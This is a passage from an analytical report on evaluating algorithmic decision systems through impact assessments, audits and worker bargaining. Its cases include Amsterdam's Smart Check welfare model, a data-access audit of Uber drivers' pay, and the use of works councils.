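Schemes differ in how much freedom they give organizations to choose which effects to assess. In Canada, the Treasury Board Secretariat writes the questions, so a department can't drop health or income from the list, though it can still decide whether the stakes are "very high". Article 27 of the EU AI Act gives deployers more freedom because they have to identify the specific risks themselves. A bank that uses AI to score its call-centre agents could list inaccurate transcription as a risk and leave out the effect of constant scoring on the agents' sleep.

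There is reasonable evidence for the second premise. A lower Canadian score means fewer duties, and a private company that records a serious risk creates a document that may help someone sue it. Data & Society sees strong economic incentives for companies to keep such work internal. Consistent with that view, some New York employers reportedly paid for bias audits but never posted them. But assessors don't always have an incentive to find little risk. A civil servant who fears blame if a program fails may prefer to overstate its risks, and a company that expects to be sued may want to find a problem first.

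Even an honest assessor can miss bias. An assessor of the hospital algorithm that predicted patients' costs could have truthfully reported that its predictions were accurate and did not use race, and still missed its bias against Black patients.

Outside review could catch such omissions, but Canada's scheme makes review depend on the score. A department that underestimates its system's effects can be assigned to Level I, which requires no outside review. The Treasury Board Secretariat could reduce this problem by sending a random sample of Level I assessments to independent reviewers, which would also show how often departments score their systems too low.

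### Whether early assessment changes the design

Defenders of assessments can accept much of this criticism and reply that the main benefit comes from the team's discussions before publication, which can be useful even if the resulting document is self-serving. A team that has to ask what happens to a wrongly refused claimant may add an appeal button in an afternoon, while making the same change after launch could mean renegotiating a contract.

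There is little direct evidence for this reply. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, asked 38 university students to play roles such as product manager and complete one of three existing assessments for an imagined generative AI system. Questionnaires before and after suggested that the exercise could change how students saw the system's risks and how much responsibility they assigned to AI experts for addressing them. The students also doubted that people could foresee or prevent much harm by using the forms. The study measured the students' opinions, not whether the assessments changed a system's design, and the students were not working to a launch deadline.

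Environmental assessment has a longer record than algorithmic assessment. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor studied how two US agencies responded to the National Environmental Policy Act. He argued that an agency's environmental specialists gained influence partly because outside critics could challenge its decisions. If the same holds for algorithms, early assessment will change more designs where outsiders can demand answers.

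Canada could produce better evidence of whether assessments change designs with little extra work, because departments already complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. They publish only the later version, so readers can't tell whether a safeguard was in the original plan or came from the assessment. Publishing both versions would show what changed, but not why. For stronger evidence, a government could randomly choose which projects get a full assessment early and which get one just before launch, then ask reviewers who don't know the timing to compare the designs.

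An early assessment is also the bank's last chance to record agents' sick days and job strain before the program starts. The bank will need those figures if it uses a staggered rollout to check its predictions.

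## Audits: access, independence and evidence gathered by affected people

Once the bank's scoring program is running, an audit can check the impact assessment's predictions. The bank could use its own staff or pay a contractor. Outsiders such as researchers, journalists or a union could also audit the program, with or without the bank's consent. Staff can usually see the most, but they answer to the managers who bought the program. A contractor sees what the contract allows and may want the bank to hire it again. Outsiders are the freest to publish bad news but usually have the least access.

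### What each kind of access can answer

| Access to | What an auditor can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether the score changes when only the caller's accent changes | Whether team leaders act on the score |
| The code and documents | Which data and thresholds the program uses | How the rules affect real agents |
| Decision records | Who lost a bonus, and how often managers overrode the score | Whether the decisions were right, and what happened next |
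| Outcome records | Whether pay or sick leave changed | Which part of the system caused the change |
| One agent's own screen | What the program showed her and what she earned | How it treated everyone else, and why |

Auditors sometimes need other records more than technical access. An auditor who has all the code but no payroll data can't tell an agent whether the program lowered her pay. Payslips alone don't explain why pay changed. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026), a policy memo, argues that regulators need the "decision trail": the data a system used, the rule it applied, what changed and who approved it. If an agent's pay falls by £150, only the trail shows whether a low score, a manager or a mistyped threshold caused it.

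### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of investigations into applications find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a report by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. It also wanted the model to outperform its caseworkers and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

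The model scored applications on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. But it trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, from which the model could learn the caseworkers' mistakes.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how journalists audited the algorithm. The city gave them code, documents and several versions of the model, but European privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records. The journalists therefore designed tests for city staff to run on the real data, and received only totals for each group. They had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

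The totals for the first version give conflicting answers about whether it was fair.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

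Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted every group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. That measure is the product of two numbers:

wrongly flagged share of a group = share with nothing to investigate × chance that the model flags such a person

The table implies that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants gave the city nothing to investigate. If the city had brought the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7% in both groups, the model would still have flagged 34% of the blameless non-Dutch applicants and 26% of the blameless Dutch ones. These figures also depend on the labels, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

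### Before correction, after correction and in live use

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few deployers do. They instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

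The team then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. The gap by nationality almost disappeared on the city's chosen measure, but it grew on the table's last measure. A gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, also grew. Before the pilot's results were available, the city stated in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

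In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The flagging threshold was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applications. A higher threshold would have reduced investigations, but the reversal is harder to explain.

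The city's own account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the model's performance is more convincing because they published the totals behind it. The two accounts of bias may be compatible. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time.

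In November 2023, the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too. A draft letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describes a plan to measure that bias by adding random checks to the ones staff make when something looks suspicious. Without random checks, the city learns little about the problems caseworkers miss in each group.

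### The objection that fairness figures did not address

The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and interest-group representatives that included benefit recipients, told the city in March 2022 to stop the project. It objected to the use of variables such as age, which the city then removed. Removing variables could not address the council's other objections. It considered processing applicants' personal data in this way disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it objected to the lack of democratic control.

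The city's fairness measure compares one group's burden with another's. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of every group, the measure would have shown no bias, even though 140 of every 1,000 applicants would have faced a needless investigation. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, wanted to know whether the system would benefit her at all. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

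A defender of Smart Check could reply that caseworkers also examine personal data, and that stopping the model did not remove their bias. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated. This reply answers the complaint about bias better than the one about proportionality, which also applies to the caseworkers' checks. The city abolished the council in January 2024 because, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), the council system was not working properly.

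### Uber drivers request their own records

When a company won't open its systems to auditors, affected people may still be able to demand their own records. Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used this right to audit Uber drivers' pay in the UK. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, made the requests for 258 drivers, whose records covered more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. A session with 15 drivers helped the researchers decide what to measure.

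They calculated hourly pay by adding up each week's payments and charges and dividing the total by the hours worked. Uber counts as work only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal also counted time spent waiting with the app on, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. From 2020 to 2024, drivers averaged £29.46 an hour on Uber's definition but £15.98 on the tribunal's, before costs such as fuel and insurance.

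Uber used to base fares on time and distance and take a fixed 25%. In February 2023, it introduced dynamic pricing in London, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay including waiting, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay excluding waiting, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
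| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. The last row compares the period from January 2020 to February 2022, which includes much of the pandemic, with the period from March 2023 to October 2024.

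Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average hourly earnings fell 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, although that drop was 14%. They may not have adjusted the 114 drivers' figures for inflation.

Pay also became harder to predict, at least for a time. The researchers trained models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in the next. The model trained on 2021 trips predicted 2022 pay well (R² = 0.84, where 1 is perfect), but the one trained on 2022 trips failed completely for 2023. The model trained on 2023 trips then worked well for 2024 (R² = 0.89), so drivers may be able to relearn which trips pay well.

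Binns and colleagues quote Uber's reply to earlier press reports that it took up to 47% of a fare. A spokesman said such rates were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that Uber's share had been stable for years. The study's mean supports this, but more than half of the drivers still received less than 75% of their fares on average. For example, if Uber kept 29% of four drivers' fares and 9% of a fifth's, its mean share would be 25%, but four of the five drivers would receive less than 75%.

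The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Pay fell by 14% with waiting time included but by only 3% without it, so longer waits explain much of the drop. Uber had also brought in many new drivers, which could have lengthened waits even without dynamic pricing. Dynamic pricing reached the rest of the UK by summer 2023. Comparing cities that got it early with those that got it later could help separate these causes, but Uber has not announced the exact dates.

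### Small samples and volunteers

Workers elsewhere have gathered similar evidence. Binns and colleagues took inspiration from the Shipt Calculator, which researchers developed with worker groups so that workers for the delivery app Shipt could track and share data on their pay. The data showed that a new pay algorithm affected workers unevenly. A newer tool, FairFare, pools American drivers' data to estimate Uber's share of fares. It influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers about the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it.

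Records from a few people can also be revealing. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Len Sherman of Columbia Business School analysed 50,000 trips by three veteran drivers in Florida and Texas. On 100 nearly identical trips by one driver, the insurance and operating costs that Uber reported ranged from $13.75 to $50. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay explained the differences, while the day, time and type of service did not.

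However, 50,000 trips by three people reveal little about drivers in general, because trips by the same driver tend to be alike. Suppose k drivers each contribute m trips, and differences between drivers account for a share ρ of the variation in pay. For estimating average pay, the trips are then worth about

km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, Sherman's 50,000 trips are worth about 30, and the 1.5 million in the British study about 2,600.

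Collecting more trips doesn't correct for bias in who volunteers. The 258 drivers come from about 100,000 in the UK, and people with a grievance may be more likely to request their data. Weighting can correct for differences that researchers can observe, such as age, but not for grievances. In the sample, 58% of drivers were under 40, compared with 32% of private-hire drivers in London, so researchers could count each driver under 40 as 0.55 of a person and each older driver as 1.6.

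Researchers can also calculate how strong self-selection would have to be to overturn a result. In this sample, 93 drivers lost pay and 21 gained. If fewer than half of all drivers actually lost pay, those who lost must have been more than 4.4 times as likely to volunteer as those who gained. Selection that strong is possible, but it would be a large effect. The sample of 114 also leaves out drivers who quit after the change, some of whom may have lost the most. A public record of every trip would avoid both problems, and cities such as New York and Chicago already publish trip data.

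### When the deployer pays the auditor

A paid audit can inform affected people only if it uses a standard that the client did not choose to suit itself, because Smart Check could look fair on one measure and unfair on another. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), from Eindhoven University of Technology, points out that lawyers and data scientists often don't know how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

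The auditor also needs to see how the system works in practice. Deloitte approved Smart Check before the live pilot, so it could not have seen the bias that appeared there. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. That is a good reason to repeat an audit after launch.

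Auditors must also be free to publish their findings, unlike those in New York whose clients reportedly paid for bias audits and then withheld them. Someone must also be able to act on the findings.

A Dutch case comes close to meeting these conditions. After press reports that its checks on student grants selected too many students with a migration background, the student-finance agency DUO commissioned an audit from Algorithm Audit, a non-profit. DUO published the resulting report, *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*, on its website. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), the agency's risk profile contributed to indirect discrimination from 2012 to 2023. An audit can therefore be useful even when the deployer pays for it, although in this case journalists had raised the problem first. The bank could make its own audit more credible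 by letting the union help choose the auditor and by committing to publish the report before anyone knows what it will find.

### A framework for outside assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes "assurance", meaning repeated checks of both a system's results and the way an organisation builds and runs it. The paper uses "audit" for a narrower check of the system's results, usually after deployment.

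The assurer identifies people in six roles, from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects. She interviews them and collects the data, code, models and documents. She then grades the process and the outcomes at each stage, from the original purpose to monitoring, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The lowest of the four overall grades is "inadequate access", so an organisation that withholds its records can't get a good grade.

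At the first stage, the assurer asks whether using AI brings a net benefit over the status quo, which gives the examination a baseline that many audits lack. But a net benefit can still leave some people worse off, so the assurer also needs to ask who gains and who loses. The framework gives all its subcategories equal weight, which is convenient for a general tool but less suitable for housing, where a wrong refusal matters more than a gap in the paperwork.

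Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a company's tool for tagging documents, which was no longer in use, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the tagging tool and seven about the housing tool, three of whom used it. None of the 11 took part as a member of an affected community, although the framework includes that role. Six experts also assessed the framework. The researchers call their evidence exploratory and say that a proper test of effectiveness would require a long-term randomised study.

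### Measuring unequal treatment without exposing people

To check whether a system treats an ethnic or religious group worse, an auditor needs to know who belongs to it. People may have good reasons to keep this from an employer or a welfare office. Amsterdam does not ask welfare applicants about their religion or origin, and the audit of Smart Check compared nationalities instead. That comparison counts a Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco as Dutch, which can hide serious harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

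An auditor could ask people to state their ethnicity voluntarily and keep the answers away from the deployer. But those who most fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer. She could instead guess it from names or postcodes. Suppose two groups are equal in size, the guesses put a share e of each group in the other one, and the mistakes have nothing to do with how the system treated people. Then

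measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)

If 20% of the guesses about people's ethnicity are wrong, a true gap of 10 percentage points looks like 6. If the mistakes are related to how people were treated, the measured gap could be too large or too small. Guessing also creates a record of people's supposed ethnicity without their consent.

A statistics office can avoid much of this by linking records and returning only totals. In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands gave DUO and its auditor, Algorithm Audit, group-level figures on the origin of students at different steps of the grant checks, for five years between 2014 and 2022. The figures arrived after the first audit report, so Algorithm Audit analysed them in an addendum. However, totals limit what an auditor can examine later. If she has figures for women and for migrants but not for migrant women, she can't work out the figures for that group.

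In Amsterdam's arrangement, the deployer runs the auditor's tests. This lets the auditor ask more questions but relies on the deployer to run the tests correctly. An independent body could hold the data and run the tests instead, but people would have to trust it with their records.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* tests a method that needs no data on demographic groups. A tool of this kind can cluster people by the characteristics the deployer records, then look for clusters that the system treats unusually badly. If it finds, for example, that the system selects young students on short courses far more often than others, the auditor still has to find out who those students are and whether there is a good reason for selecting them. The tool can miss bias against a demographic group whose members are spread evenly across the clusters.

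## Consultation and bargaining as part of evaluation

Auditors may find that a scoring program harms a bank's call-centre agents, but they usually can't make the bank change it. The agents often notice the harm first, and in many workplaces they have representatives who can raise it with the employer. Their contribution to an evaluation depends on how much influence the employer gives them, or has to give them.

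### Informing, choosing and deciding

Affected people can contribute to an evaluation by supplying information. Agents on the bereavement line might tell the bank's evaluator that the program marks them down for speaking slowly, which the evaluator might not have thought to check. Consulting them requires little from the bank, but the bank can ignore what they say.

Agents can also help choose the measures. The bank might propose calls per hour and customer ratings, and the agents might add sleep, job strain and the chance to pause after a distressing call. CEPS's *Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025) argues that such software can damage or improve jobs depending on what it optimises, so choosing the measures early can change the program as well as the evaluation. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2025), a study of a logistics company, divides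 algorithmic management into three phases: setting goals, producing data and analysing data. Agents who join only in the last phase can dispute a score, but by then the bank has already chosen what to measure.

Finally, agents have power over the system if the bank needs their consent to link scores to pay, or has to switch the program off when harm passes an agreed limit. Surveying all 400 agents does not give them this power, and a union that can block a program may still not know whether it harms anyone.

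### Works councils and collective agreements

A company's employees elect a works council to represent them in dealings with management. It is separate from a trade union, which workers choose to join, though union members often sit on works councils. Depending on the council's rights, the bank may have to tell it about the program (information), hear its opinion without being bound by it (consultation), or get its agreement (co-determination). *Contested Transparency* (Burdin, Dughera and colleagues, 2023) reports that employers in Austria, Germany and the Netherlands need a works council's approval to introduce technology that monitors employees.

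A collective agreement is a contract between a union and an employer, or a group of employers, that sets pay and conditions for the workers it covers. It can also include rules about software, such as a right for workers to see and correct their scores. American workers rely mainly on these contracts because the United States has no comparable system of works councils.

### An experiment in three German firms

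*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) tested whether consultation can benefit both firms and workers. The OECD study was a laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms. It simulated an algorithmic management system and altered it in ways that affected the firm's productivity and workers' job quality. In consultations, workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they judged would preserve the firm's productivity gains and improve workers' jobs.

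That is the participants' judgment of a simulated system, not a measurement of output at a factory that had installed one. Aloisi and De Stefano make a stronger claim, that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". The participants may well be right, since between them they know the business and the work, but people who have just negotiated a compromise also have some reason to think well of it.

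Milanez recommends further studies with more participants and in other sectors and countries. The choice of country could matter a good deal, because German managers know that a works council can refuse its approval and so may listen more carefully than managers who can go ahead without it. A company with many sites could test an agreed design by installing it at randomly chosen sites and the managers' original design at the others, then comparing output and job strain six months later.

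### What American union members report

For *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) surveyed 1,634 American union members in January and February 2025. The survey asked whether their contracts required employers to do any of six things, such as notifying workers before introducing electronic monitoring or automated tracking tools. Of the members surveyed, 38% reported at least one such provision and 42% didn't know. If everyone else answered correctly, the share with at least one provision could be from 38% to 80%. A duty to notify workers was the most common provision, at 23%.

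On five-point scales, members who reported a provision also scored 0.55 points higher for feeling that they understood how tracking tools affected their jobs, and 0.75 points higher for feeling that they had meaningful input into how technology was used. Both figures are adjusted for sector, union and personal characteristics. The pattern was not the same for all six provisions.

| What the contract requires | Linked to understanding the tools | Linked to a sense of influence |
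|---|---|---|
| Notify workers of new tools | Yes | Yes |
| Explain how the employer will use the data | Yes | Yes |
| Let workers correct the data | Yes | Yes |
| Let workers see the data | No | Yes |
| Let workers dispute decisions | Yes | No |
| Limit what the employer collects | No | No |

A limit on data collection restricts the employer more than a notice does, yet members who reported such a limit felt no more influential, possibly because nobody notices data that an employer never collected. A sense of influence is therefore a poor measure of what a contract achieves. Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that the survey can't show that contracts caused the differences. An agent who is interested in technology may know her contract better and feel more confident about the software, even if the contract changed nothing. Neither survey question covers pay, stress or injuries.

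In the nine industries with data on both the provisions and monitoring, the provisions were, if anything, less common where workers reported more monitoring. About a quarter of all members said they understood the tools but disagreed that they had any influence over technology at work.

### Why representatives may lead to more monitoring

In a 2019 survey of more than 21,000 European workplaces in 28 countries, Burdin and colleagues found that workplaces with employee representation were more likely to use data analytics to monitor performance. One might have expected elected representatives to keep such monitoring out.

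In their explanation, an employer installs monitoring only if it raises profit. Monitoring can help organise work better, and it makes the threat of dismissal more credible. But it costs money, and workers who resent it may put in less effort. Workers' representatives can limit the use of the data for punishment, which reduces the employer's gain from threats but also the workers' resentment. The invented figures below show how such limits could reverse the employer's decision.

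| Effect of monitoring on yearly profit | Without representatives | With representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Better organisation | +£30,000 | +£30,000 |
| More effort from fear of dismissal | +£25,000 | +£10,000 |
| Less effort from resentment | −£40,000 | −£10,000 |
| Cost of the system | −£20,000 | −£20,000 |
| Total | −£5,000 | +£10,000 |

Workplaces with representatives may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also used legal size thresholds. If employees gain a right to representatives once a workplace has 50 staff, for example, workplaces with 49 and 51 employees should be much alike, except that the larger ones are more likely to have representatives. A jump in monitoring at 50 would suggest that representation caused it, unless other rules start at the same size or some employers deliberately stay below the threshold. This comparison also showed more monitoring where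 representation was more common.

The result measures how many workplaces monitor their staff, not how monitoring affects the staff. More monitoring under better rules could help or harm them. Other evidence on adoption is also mixed. Burdin and colleagues cite a German study by Genz and colleagues, which found that works councils reduced the use of digital technologies except in plants where many people did physically demanding work.

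### Countries with strong institutions differ in other ways

*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) found in the AIM-WORK survey that some forms of algorithmic management were associated with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in Central and Eastern member states. In Western member states, job quality was generally neither better nor worse where employers used such software. The researchers argue that labour market institutions, such as unions and works councils, are key to preventing harm.

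The map alone can't establish that explanation, though it is reasonable. The same paper finds closer monitoring and more routine in manual work than in intellectual jobs. Suppose software lowers autonomy by 10 points in manual jobs and has no effect in intellectual ones. The average loss would be 6 points in a country where 60% of the affected workers do manual jobs and 2 points where 20% do, even if both countries had identical unions. Comparing people in the same occupation would remove this difference but leave differences in wages, labour inspection and the software that employers buy. With only 27 countries, researchers can't separate many such factors at once.

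Selection can also make unions look worse than they are. Writing for the OECD, Cazes, Garnero and colleagues point out that poor conditions may motivate workers to join a union, and that unions may concentrate on the firms that most need improvement. They found that the working environment was better on average in countries where unions and employers' associations were well organised and collective agreements had wide coverage. But a comparison between firms could show worse conditions where a union is present, because the bad conditions came first.

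A better study would follow the same workplaces before and after they gained representatives and introduced software. Researchers could also measure job strain on each side of Burdin and colleagues' size thresholds.

### The case for bargaining

Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers need to bargain over software, not just give their opinion of it. They say continuous measurement gives employers more control than traditional supervision. Workers who hear about a system shortly before installation have no real influence, so bargaining has to cover both the decision to introduce a system and its design. They also want employers to remain responsible when an outside company supplies the software. De Stefano and Taes (2022), in *Algorithmic management and collective bargaining*, had already called bargaining the most suitable way to regulate such systems. Atkinson and Collins likewise prefer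 bargaining before deployment to lawsuits afterwards.

The point about timing supports early consultation as much as it supports bargaining, since an employer could address it by asking its staff six months before choosing a program. Bargaining has an advantage over consultation when an employer hears a good objection and would rather ignore it.

Employers often don't consult the right people. In the OECD's survey of managers, 63% of firms said they consulted workers, but those consulted were mainly managers, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD. If the bank consulted its team leaders, it would be asking the people who use the program about its effects on the agents.

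The American survey gives some support to the idea that power matters. Unions that had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a provision on monitoring or automated management, and so were unions that invited members to bargaining sessions. But the German experiment, which Aloisi and De Stefano cite in support of participation, tested consultation rather than bargaining, so it can't show how much a right to refuse would add.

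### Agreeing when to stop

Bargaining could also settle what happens when an evaluation gives an uncertain result. Suppose the bank introduces its program in stages and estimates that it adds 0.6 sick days per agent per year, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 1.4 days.

The bank might propose continuing the program unless the evaluation shows harm, in which case it would continue here because the interval includes zero. The union might propose stopping it unless the evaluation rules out an increase of more than half a day, and the program would then stop because the interval includes larger increases. Both sides could accept every figure and still reach opposite conclusions. They therefore need to agree on who bears the burden of proof as well as on the measures, preferably before either side sees the results. The better rule depends on how serious a mistake would be, so a program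 that might injure people should face a stricter rule than one that reorders a list of calls.

### Delay and cost

Negotiations can hold up a useful system. If an alarm for drowsy lorry drivers would prevent two crashes a month, six months of talks would mean 12 avoidable crashes. The finding that workplaces with representatives use more monitoring suggests that representatives don't generally block technology, but it doesn't show how long they take to approve it. The parties could limit the delay by setting a deadline after which an arbitrator decides, or by starting with a trial that either side can end.

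Consultation also takes staff time. If eight agents each spend 20 hours on it and their time costs the bank £20 an hour, the total is £3,200, excluding any fees for outside experts. That is a small sum for a large bank but might be a burden for a shop with ten employees. Employers may also fear that representatives will trade their approval of software for higher pay. Studies cited by Burdin and colleagues found that co-determination has no effect on wages or a very small positive one, which suggests that such trading rarely happens on a large scale.

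Asking staff can save money too. A German bakery chain asked workers and managers to rate its checklists and used their answers to choose two to remove, and sales rose. This is evidence that the information from staff is valuable, but not that staff should have a veto, because the company kept the final decision.

### Representatives without technical expertise

An employer can give workers' representatives a formal right to approve software they can't assess. INCODING, a research project that studied an industrial company and a delivery service in Germany, concluded that neither works council could analyse and shape the technology. Managers firmly denied using the data to discipline workers, but a works council said this happened informally. An auditor with the decision records could check whether managers had looked up workers' data shortly before warning them. For this, the council would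 need to know which records to request, but not how to read code.

Training and outside advice could close some of the gap. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* proposes plans, checklists and a moderated discussion in which representatives help specify what a system should do. The foundation belongs to Germany's trade union confederation, and the project tried out its methods in offices and factories. Haipeter et al. (2024) present Deutsche Telekom's rules on AI as a well-known case in which co-determination by the works council had important effects. Deutsche Telekom is a very large company, however, and a small firm's council is unlikely to have similar resources.

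Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, accepts that works councils can't manage this alone and calls for standards above company level. A sector-wide agreement would let hundreds of small workplaces share one expert. But it would fit each workplace less well, since a limit on calls per hour that suits a bank may be wrong for an emergency helpline.

### Bargains at someone else's expense

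Employee representatives answer to the employees who elected them. Suppose the bank's union wins an agreement that the program won't score permanent staff, and the bank then sends the most difficult calls to agency workers, whom it still scores. An evaluator who surveyed only permanent staff would record a success. The agreement could also hurt customers if it let agents end long calls when their shifts finish. Current employees may also prefer a hiring program that favours people they recommend over other applicants.

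The union should still be included, because without it the permanent staff would have less protection and the agency workers would probably be no better protected. But the evaluator can't treat the union's consent as the consent of everyone the program affects. She should count outcomes for agency workers and customers separately, and invite people who can speak for them, such as a consumer group, before the two sides settle the terms. There is little evidence yet on how well such arrangements work.

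### When affected people have no workplace in common

Job applicants are even harder to represent. They don't know one another, many will never deal with the employer again, and those who still hope for a job have a reason not to complain. They can't strike, and no union contract covers them.

Advocacy groups can fill part of this gap, and they have been most successful at supplying information. Worker Info Exchange obtained the records that researchers used to study Uber's pay in Britain, and data from the FairFare tool influenced a law in Colorado. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* gives detailed examples of practices that platforms could adopt, but recommendations alone do not change working conditions. The people these groups speak for usually do not elect them, so a group may pursue the cases that suit its campaign.

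Panels can have a formal role but little power. Amsterdam removed some variables from its welfare model after the Participation Council objected, but the council could not stop the project, which continued for another 20 months.

Lawsuits can give scattered people more leverage, as the applicants suing Workday are trying to show. Gaudio (2024), in *Litigating the Algorithmic Boss in the EU*, argues that unions can use court cases to enforce workers' rights, mobilise workers and strengthen later bargaining, but that they tend to sue only when a case fits their wider strategy. A case about rejected applicants may not fit that strategy. For workers in general, the Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Worker Power and the Voice in the AI Response Report* (2024) recommends sector-wide oversight and access to a human before a decision such as a dismissal becomes final. A body that oversees a whole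 sector could give applicants seats, which a works council at one employer has little reason to do.

An independent organisation could also draw a panel at random from everyone who applied, including those whom the program rejected and those who dropped out. It should do so after the vacancies have closed, so that nobody has to flatter the employer. Random selection avoids relying on volunteers with grievances, but a small panel can easily miss a small group. If a share p of applicants belongs to the group, the chance that a panel of n people includes at least one of them is

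1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of applicants use a screen reader, software that reads text aloud to blind people, a randomly chosen panel of 20 applicants has a 33% chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of 100 has about an 87% chance. The organisation would need to reserve places for them, because they may be the only people able to explain that the online test doesn't work for them. The panel could then help choose what to measure, such as unpaid hours spent on interviews or the chance to correct a mistake. Unless the employer agreed in advance to be bound by the panel's findings, the panel would still need a regulator or a court to stop the employer's program.
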